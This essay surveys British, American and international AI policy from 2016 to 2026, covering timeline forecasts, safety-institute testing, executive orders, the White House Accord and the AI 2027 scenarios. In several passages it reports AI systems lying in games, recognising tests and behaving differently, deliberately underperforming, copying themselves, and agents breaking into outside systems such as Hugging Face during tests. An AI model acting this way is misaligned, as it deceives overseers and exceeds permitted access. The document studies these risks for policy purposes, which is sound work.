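They reported both sides of the debate over timelines. Several leading companies thought that within the decade they might build AI that outperformed experts at most economically valuable tasks. In some surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. Yet "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect it within twenty years.

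Spread evenly over the twelve years from 2023, the 10% estimate comes to about 0.9% a year, or about 8% over a ten-year planning horizon. A £10 million safeguard that was ready immediately but mattered only if human-level AI arrived would be worth buying if it prevented about £120 million in losses in that case. So "low probability", the white paper's phrase, is not a sufficient reason to wait.

The officials divided the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms included degraded public information, lost jobs and bias. The misuse risks included biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The officials thought current models had a limited effect on biological and chemical risks, and noted that studies had not yet established whether the models helped more than a web search.

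The officials gave loss of control much more space than the White House had in 2016. They described two ways this could happen. People might gradually hand important decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, until taking them back became too costly. Or an AI system might actively reduce human control, if it was disposed to do so, through a bad actor's instructions or an unintended goal, and capable enough to overcome countermeasures. The officials saw early signs of relevant abilities. For example, models could maintain lies in simple games, and people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model tended to move towards its opinion. But no system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet unaided. The officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", and recommended more research "regardless of likelihood".

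The government ranked risks differently when it used a shorter planning horizon. Another official assessment, reposted in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023), covered only the period to 2025. In it, the government ranked digital dangers such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images highest for both likelihood and impact. It expected physical dangers to grow as companies built generative AI into more physical systems, including critical infrastructure.

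### Five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The resulting UK Government paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, reported that their estimates for the first AGI ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The office warned that many who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so, but also that independent experts usually could not examine the companies' systems.

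The office then questioned whether AGI was a useful concept for policy. A model that far exceeded people at some tasks but failed at others could be dangerous, even though few would call it AGI. The office therefore asked which abilities would make a model risky. It also wrote five scenarios for 2030, combining different assumptions about capability, ownership, safety, use and international relations.

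| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source agents that plan and act with startling autonomy | Accidents, cyberattacks and attempts to make bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Narrow but capable systems that automate many jobs | Unemployment, poverty and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems from many suppliers | Fraud, scams and political interference |
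| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company's system that seems to be AGI | Evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding something |
| AI disappoints | Little beyond better versions of 2023 systems | Bias, errors, misuse and stagnant productivity |

The office left out any largely favourable future because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficulties. It also left out new government measures. The scenarios are therefore a poor guide to how likely trouble was, but they present job losses and bias alongside loss of control without requiring agreement on a date. In the first scenario, after a breakthrough in the late 2020s, agents hijack computing resources to complete their tasks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, so the scenario may have placed this kind of behaviour too late.

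The office wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, though many experts thought one very unlikely. This wording puts some of the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger, whereas the white paper had put it on those who wanted to act. But the office shared part of the critics' concern, warning that it would be "inefficient" to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones. It thought work on present harms was good preparation for "some" future risks, a weaker form of the White House's same-policies argument of 2016.

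### How the AI Safety Institute replaced forecasts with tests

The experts consulted by the Government Office for Science disagreed about dates but agreed more closely about which abilities would be most worrying. These were autonomy, evading shutdown (including by self-copying), cooperation with other AI systems, awareness of being tested, and self-improvement. The office noted that there were no agreed measures of these abilities. Developing such measures became a main task of the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce and which Sunak launched at Bletchley. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government's February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, called the institute the first state-backed body of its kind in the world.

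Testing measures how much of a task a model can do now, rather than predicting when AI will be able to do it. Researchers choose a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network, and divide it into tasks that range from beginner to expert level. They give a model the tools an attacker would have and record how often it succeeds, comparing it with people where possible. They repeat the tests on later models to find a trend. Officials who disagree about AGI can still agree on what to do if a model passes a given test.

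In May 2024 the institute published its first results, for five unnamed models. Some answered chemistry and biology questions at PhD level. They could solve computer-security exercises set for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. All were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for bypassing their safeguards.

The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, recorded how far models had moved in about two years.

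| What the institute measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Success at apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10% in early 2024 | 50% in 2025 |
| Success at software tasks that take a person an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in 2025 |
| Success at simplified tests of skills needed for self-copying | 5% in 2023 | 60% in 2025 |
| Time experts needed to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

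In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks usually requiring more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided, measured by how long they take people, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length would double three times in two years, for example from one hour to eight. Extending the trend this way is a forecast, but it starts from a measured value, and the next round of tests can confirm or correct the rate.

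Tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A simplified test of self-copying omits obstacles that a model would meet outside the laboratory, such as people trying to stop it. A model's failure on a test shows only that the testers didn't get it to do the task. Officials warned in 2023 that better prompts, tools or supporting software could reveal abilities that earlier tests had missed. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, as evaluators fear in the "knife edge" scenario.

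### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous year, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

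Bias thus moved down the list even though it was one of the best-documented harms. At Bletchley, officials had given it its own section, with examples from hiring, lending and healthcare. They had called discrimination by a model "a kind of alignment problem", meaning that the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The reason for the change was more likely political, since bias was already happening and no new forecast could explain the move. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for AI that was inclusive and ethical as well as safe.

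The institute kept loss of control on the list despite its new name, and continued to test for self-copying and for models that deliberately underperform. It also continued some work on social questions. For its 2025 trends report, it surveyed people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the previous year.

### The International AI Safety Report

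The governments at Bletchley also wanted a shared account of the science. Britain commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who had commented on a draft of the discussion paper. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report of May 2024, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. The reports summarise evidence but do not recommend particular policies.

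The International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement about timelines instead of settling it. The 2025 edition says that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. The dispute was partly about whether developers could keep making progress by using more computing power and data, or would need new ideas. Governments with very different expectations can therefore endorse the same text, and none of them can cite a scientific consensus that AGI is distant. But without probabilities, an official can't work out whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

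The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, introduced the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof. It described two ways to ease the dilemma. Companies or governments can decide in advance which evidence of danger will trigger which precautions, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Both let people prepare without first agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

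The editions differ most in how they describe misuse.

| Edition | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | No clear evidence that models help more than the internet does | No substantial evidence that models can automate sophisticated attacks | Current systems lack the ability; experts disagree about future ones |
| January 2025 | One model's plans often rated better than those of experts with PhDs | Models handle tasks of low and medium difficulty; state-backed attackers are exploring their use | Current systems still lack the ability; opinions on the next several years vary greatly |
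| February 2026 | Several companies added safeguards because tests could not rule out serious help to novices | An agent found 77% of the flaws in real software in a competition; criminals and state-linked groups use AI | Current systems still lack the ability, but are improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously |

On biological weapons, the experts first found no clear evidence of extra danger, and later reported that companies could no longer rule it out. The later finding doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help, and written plans leave out practical laboratory skills. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer because it includes models' measured performance and their actual use by attackers, but the experts remained unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

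The International AI Safety Report's conclusion about loss of control changed least. All three editions judged that current systems could not cause it, but the supporting evidence became less reassuring. The 2026 edition reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which could allow dangerous abilities to go unnoticed before release. A government that relied on the headline judgement would have missed considerable changes in the underlying abilities over two years.

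An annual report also proved too slow. The experts finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had far exceeded earlier ones on difficult tests of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication in January. In October 2025 his team issued a shorter "key update" on capabilities and their implications for risk, explaining that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year. A second update in November covered technical safeguards and companies' risk management. With the updates, official summaries followed technical results sooner, but each government still had to decide whether to change its policy.

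### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a study of how AI might progress by 2030. It described four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 is not much more capable than it was in 2025. If it accelerates, AI matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive abilities. The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible on the available evidence.

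The British scenarios of 2023 had the same end date as the OECD's, but the Government Office for Science varied politics, ownership and safety along with capability. Its scenarios therefore show how a moderately capable technology could do great harm in a badly governed world. The OECD varied mainly the speed of technical progress, which makes its scenarios easier to check against new test results. An official could use the OECD's scenarios to decide which future is becoming more likely, and the British ones to consider what might go wrong in it.

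In 2023, British experts' estimates for the arrival of AGI ran from 2025 to never, and officials could place most of that range beyond any normal planning horizon. The OECD instead described outcomes that were all less than five years away, ranging from a standstill in AI progress to human-level AI. A government that accepts the OECD's range can still doubt that AGI will come by 2030, but a ten-year strategy that omits the possibility would leave out one of the OECD's four plausible outcomes.

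## The United States from 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that covered both biased algorithms and models that might evade human control. Over the next three years, many American officials and advisers came to think that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, but they disagreed about what to fear. Some worried mainly about weapons and accidents that nobody could contain and wanted to restrain AI development, while others worried mainly that China would build such AI first and wanted to speed development up.

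### Biden's executive order

The first section of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists harms that were mostly already happening: "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. Later sections assign federal agencies tasks on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy.

Another section covered models that probably did not exist yet. Companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, their security measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the model's safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Owners also had to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such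 a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

Executive Gov (2023) stated that AI developers would have to give the government their safety results before releasing a model, but the requirement applied only above a threshold of training computation. The threshold was more than 300 times the computation used for GPT-3, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold. The officials who chose it were therefore assuming that the serious dangers would begin roughly one generation of models after GPT-4.

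The 2023 executive order on AI named three dangers when it defined the models companies had to report. A model might help people without expertise make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Loss of control, which the White House had only proposed to monitor in 2016, was now one of three grounds for the legal duty to report.

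The duty was modest, since companies needed no permission to train or release a model and had no test to pass. It was also easy to undo, because Biden had imposed it by an order that the next president could revoke. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*).

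The Republican platform of 2024 had promised the repeal on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, not because any forecast had changed. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The government had dropped the reporting duty just as companies were starting to cross its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a week after Vance's speech, took more than that to train.

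### The national security memorandum

Biden's other main text on advanced AI was a memorandum to the defence and intelligence agencies, dated 24 October 2024. The memorandum acknowledged that nobody could predict technological change with certainty, but still projected that AI would become more powerful and more general. It based this on the causes of recent progress, which were better algorithms and chips, more investment and larger training datasets, and which showed little sign of weakening. Anyone can check whether these trends continue, so the assumption is easier to correct than the unsourced "decades away" that the National Security Commission on AI gave in 2021.

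The memorandum addressed both the race and the danger of catastrophe. Biden told agencies to adopt AI faster, attract foreign specialists, help companies build power supplies and data centres, and protect American laboratories from spies. He also told the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release. The testers were to look for abilities useful in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons, and for signs that a system could act on its own. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear dangers. In a companion framework, officials forbade agencies to use AI in a way that removed people from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

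After leaving office, Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan was more specific about dates. In March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable systems would quite likely arrive during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Someone who expected this could put either danger first, and Biden's officials tried to work on both.

### A Manhattan Project without a date

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations*, ten of which the commission considered the most important. All twelve members voted for the report.

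The commissioners suggested that Congress authorise and fund broad, multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also suggested that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX" rating, its highest priority, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others. Neither step concerned how to keep AGI under control once somebody had built it.

Neither the recommendation nor the key findings on AI gave a date for AGI. The relevant chapter, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), compared the two countries' chips, computing power, models and data. It found that the United States led in the first three and that each country had some advantages in data. It also found that China was advancing rapidly and investing heavily in AI, with "mixed success" in the competition overall. These findings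 support concern about Chinese AI, but they don't show that AGI was close or that China had a crash programme to build it.

The definition of AGI made the timing even harder to judge. The commissioners described systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine as good as an ordinary person would meet only the first half of this definition, because the second half describes superintelligence. Forecasts for human-level AI and superintelligence can differ by years, and Congress could not tell which it was being asked to fund.

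Even so, the recommendation depended on a short timeline. Putting AI orders ahead of other military supplies would make sense to anyone who wanted to build AGI first if it were three years away. There would be little reason to do so now if AGI were thirty years away, and today's lead in chips would be a poor guide to who would build it. Company leaders were publicly forecasting short timelines. In September 2024, less than three weeks before the commission closed its text, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt set up after chairing the National Security Commission on AI, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027".

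The commissioners used the implied forecast to warn that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially where moving first brings an advantage, would tip the balance of power in its favour. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, used history to make the same argument to Reuters. Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for beating China, and little intention in Congress or the new administration of regulating AI much. A proposal to race therefore had better prospects than one to slow down, regardless of the evidence on timelines.

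Trump later compared a different effort, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission, launched in November 2025, was an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research. Staff at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had also begun to look beyond AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), a commission working paper from March, kept the 2024 definition of AGI but concentrated on China's factories, which produce valuable data as they adopt open AI models. It warned that even successful limits on the computers China uses to train AI might not prevent the country from gaining advantages "rooted in its physical economy". If so, a country could reach AGI first and still fall behind in using AI.

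### The Gladstone report's opposite advice on computing power

Eight months before the commission's report, a small company called Gladstone AI published a study that the State Department had commissioned in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. The company had spoken to more than 200 people, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It noted that leading laboratories expected AGI within about five years, and it compared AGI's potential effect on global security to that of nuclear weapons. The State Department did not endorse the study's conclusions.

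The two main dangers Gladstone identified were weaponisation, in which people use AI to attack infrastructure or design pathogens, and loss of control. Gladstone saw competition between laboratories as a cause of both, because a company that stops to make its system safer may lose its lead.

| Question | Gladstone AI, March 2024 | US-China commission, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When might AGI arrive? | Within about five years, on the laboratories' own forecasts | No date in the recommendation, but urgent enough for a crash programme |
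| What is the main danger? | Weapons and loss of control | A rival getting there first |
| What should the government do about computing power? | Ban training above a set limit and license it below | Give suppliers national priority |
| What should AI companies get? | A new regulator and legal liability | Long contracts and public money |

Gladstone suggested that a new federal agency might set the upper limit just above the computation used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. It also wanted the government to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models, to tighten controls on exports of AI chips and to spend more on safety research. This advice was hardly compatible with the commission's, because under Gladstone's limit a company with a DX rating for its chips could not have legally used them to train the kind of model the commission wanted.

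Gladstone's forecast was easier to examine than the commission's because Gladstone gave a time frame and identified whose estimate it was. But it was not much stronger as evidence, because the laboratories had a commercial interest in short timelines and worried employees may have been more willing than others to talk to researchers studying catastrophe.

A practical objection was that rivals might not stop. Gladstone's proposed chip controls were meant to slow other countries while the United States organised a treaty, but they would have had to work for years against determined smuggling. Gregory Allen, who had advised intelligence officials in 2017 to take superintelligence seriously, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs. He expected it to keep asking for information about runs above a threshold. Ten months later, the new administration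 ended that policy.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's own strategy, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025. It called for faster innovation, more data centres and power stations, and exports of American AI to allies. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan presents winning the race as a security and economic imperative. In a December order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump again linked American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains".

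The plan also addressed dangerous capabilities. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers. It also proposed a Pentagon research programme on how models work internally and how to control them. The stated reason for the programme, similar to JASON's in 2017, was that the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict.

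Bias and misinformation lost the most attention, and the reason was political, as it had been in Britain that February. The plan directed the government's standards institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

It is also unclear how soon the administration expected AGI. The plan gave no date, and two weeks after its publication David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that warnings based on a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong. The Gladstone report and the commission's recommendation are therefore better evidence than the plan that people with similar timelines can focus on different risks. The Action Plan shows that the race argument does not require a short timeline, since a government can want to win a contest over chips, exports and military software without expecting human-level machines soon.

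### From early access to the White House Accord

In June 2026 Trump signed another order on frontier models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government and trusted partners secure early access, mainly to strengthen cyber defences. The order also stated that it did not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. The framework stayed confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaign groups asked Trump to publish it because outsiders could not otherwise judge what the government was reviewing.

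By then, AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests at several companies. On 29 September the heads of five AI companies and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks companies for four layers of control:

- internal checks on a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
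- an internal team that verifies whether those checks work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The risks in the Accord resemble those that triggered reporting under Biden's order. Under the Accord, companies should watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways". The last provision covers a form of loss of control, which entered a Trump administration text without any new forecast. Documented incidents had prompted the Accord after warnings about future systems had failed to produce such a response. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of safety failures so far.

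The 2023 order required companies to send test results to the government. Under the Accord, auditors instead report to the board of the company that hired them. This adds a check that the order did not require, but the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks said companies were accepting responsibility. The text allows for later laws or regulations but contains no commitment to them.

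The signatories had no dates to meet until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company should also aim to hold a board review by then. These deadlines fall only about three to four months after signing. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and still learn little about its models for months.

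### What the name "Super Intelligence" changes in law

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". His stated reason was that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use. Taken literally, the new name implies that superintelligence already exists, which would settle the debate over when it will arrive.

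The new term has much less effect in law, where it doesn't add or remove duties for any company. The order gives Super Intelligence the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay the same until amended.

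Agencies have to change the wording of their letters, websites, reports and policy papers. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department extended the rule to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old wording in legal texts and historical records. The law itself may change later. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, and Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 November. Only Congress can enact that definition. Simply replacing the term would not change which systems a law covers, but a narrower definition could.

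As a result, "superintelligence" now has two meanings. Elsewhere it still means AI far more capable than any person, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, had to explain that in the Accord it simply means AI. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in early December, a reader who applied the president's definition would have thought he wanted to ban all AI, including spam filters. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep the term for models that meet the stricter definition or come close. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

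The 2016 White House report had at least distinguished General AI from other kinds, so officials could watch for it. An agency that calls every system superintelligent needs another term to describe the AI it might have to prepare for and to say that such AI has not yet arrived.

### Should winning the race come first?

The best argument for racing is that a unilateral pause may not prevent the danger. If the United States pauses and China continues, someone still builds AGI, perhaps with weaker safeguards and certainly with less regard for American interests. A country with a comfortable lead can also take more time for testing and has more influence over international rules. Part of the effort would be useful even if AGI never came, because power stations, chips and trained engineers have other uses.

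However, a crash programme may produce AGI before safeguards are ready, and loss of control would harm the winner along with everyone else. The lead also may not last, because a rival can steal a model's weights. Most importantly, the argument assumes that the other side is also racing to build AGI. If it isn't, an American Manhattan Project may persuade it to start.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a rival would try to stop the United States from building a machine that could dominate it. The rival might sabotage data centres first, and at worst attack them. Schmidt had led the commission that told America in 2021 that it must win the AI competition. In 2025 he still wanted it to compete in chips and military AI, but thought an open race to superintelligence was too dangerous. RAND's collection *The Artificial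 General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published that September, examines how competition for AGI would affect relations between states. The belief that AGI is near can itself be dangerous, even if it is wrong, because a government that expects to lose everything next year has a motive to act now.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a crash programme cuts the chance that a rival gets AGI first from 30% to 20%, but raises the chance of losing control from 2% to 5%. Because the first risk falls by ten percentage points and the second rises by three, racing is worthwhile only if a rival's victory would be more than three-tenths as bad as losing control. An official who thinks a Chinese victory would end American freedom may accept that it would be, but someone who thinks loss of control could mean human extinction will not.

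Both sides may expect AGI in 2029, because the comparison does not include the date, although the date does affect the percentages. With less time, a present lead matters more and unfinished safety work is more dangerous, so a short timeline can strengthen both sides' convictions. Participants in RAND's exercises with an imaginary president were divided in the same way.

In its 2026 work on AGI and global risk, the Federation of American Scientists looks for measures that governments can adopt without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. Several American policies since 2023 would qualify. Protecting model weights from theft preserves a lead and keeps dangerous systems away from criminals. Testing models for their ability to help with biological weapons is useful whether the first worrying model arrives next year or in 2040, and keeping people in charge of nuclear launches is sensible at any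 level of AI capability. Supporters and critics of the AI race can back all of these policies, but they can less easily agree on a limit to training, because a country that fears losing will refuse one unless it can check that its rival is complying too.

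## Think-tank analyses built on different timelines, 2025 to 2026

Research groups outside government disagreed in the same ways, and some stated their forecasts more openly than officials did. In April 2025 two groups published opposing accounts of AI's future, twelve days apart. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon outperforms people at everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but gradually. In July a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, called superintelligence a remote prospect (*Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). In September *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) set out the position of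 AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions and opposes building policy around AGI.

| Authors | What they expected | What they put first |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI that speeds up AI research, most likely in 2027 | Loss of control and concentrated power |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Slow spread through the economy, however capable AI becomes | Resilience and ordinary institutional safeguards |
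| Brookings | No general intelligence soon, because progress had slowed | More urgent present harms |
| Loi and colleagues | No date; AGI is a possibility that society can promote or avoid | Rights, accountability and corporate power |

### How "AI 2027" arrives at its dangers

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. He and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They assumed a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, until AI does the research itself. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times the computation used for GPT-4, while its rivals trail by three to nine months. AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027.

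The dangers follow from that speed. If a company's systems improve that much in a year, its engineers have little time to check whether each new version still pursues the goals they intended, and they may lose control. If they keep control, a few people will control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to seize power. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, summed up the outcomes it had predicted as extinction or "irreversible concentration of power" in a later scenario, *AI 2040*. Biased hiring software would still do harm, but a regulator who needed two years to write rules for it would finish after it was settled whether humans kept control of AI and who held power.

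These dangers depend less on when AI begins to do research than on how quickly it improves afterwards, which forecasters call takeoff. If the same improvements took twenty years, engineers would have time to find their mistakes and rivals to catch up, so both dangers would shrink. That helps explain why the group kept the same two dangers at the top of its list while its dates moved by several years.

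### Later dates in 2025, much earlier ones in 2026

The year in the title was the one the group thought most likely for AGI, not its median, the date by which it gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect AGI to come later, because many later years share the remaining probability. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AGI, defined as AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

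| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Several newspapers compared the old most-likely year with the new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median moved by two to three years. He had already moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, partly because companies seemed to be gaining less from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lifland moved to a later date that July after correcting the group's forecasting model and seeing evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, in which experienced developers took 19%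 longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, although most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates earlier again. One was for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI agents had improved at programming faster than he expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added new methods, such as extrapolating how much AI speeds up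 programming, because nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers.

The large change came on 10 November 2026, just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put this kind of acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had a chance of under 4%. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform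 top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

The new forecast rests on strong evidence of acceleration, but its dates are less certain. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Its methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of them start from evidence about one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

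The group's advice changed more than its list of dangers. In 2025 the group wrote that *AI 2027* was not a recommendation. In November 2026 it said that pausing or substantially slowing the development of the most advanced AI was "incredibly urgent". It argued that companies were not on course to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

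### A plan with a date of its own

Between those two texts, in July, the group published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a plan they presented as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

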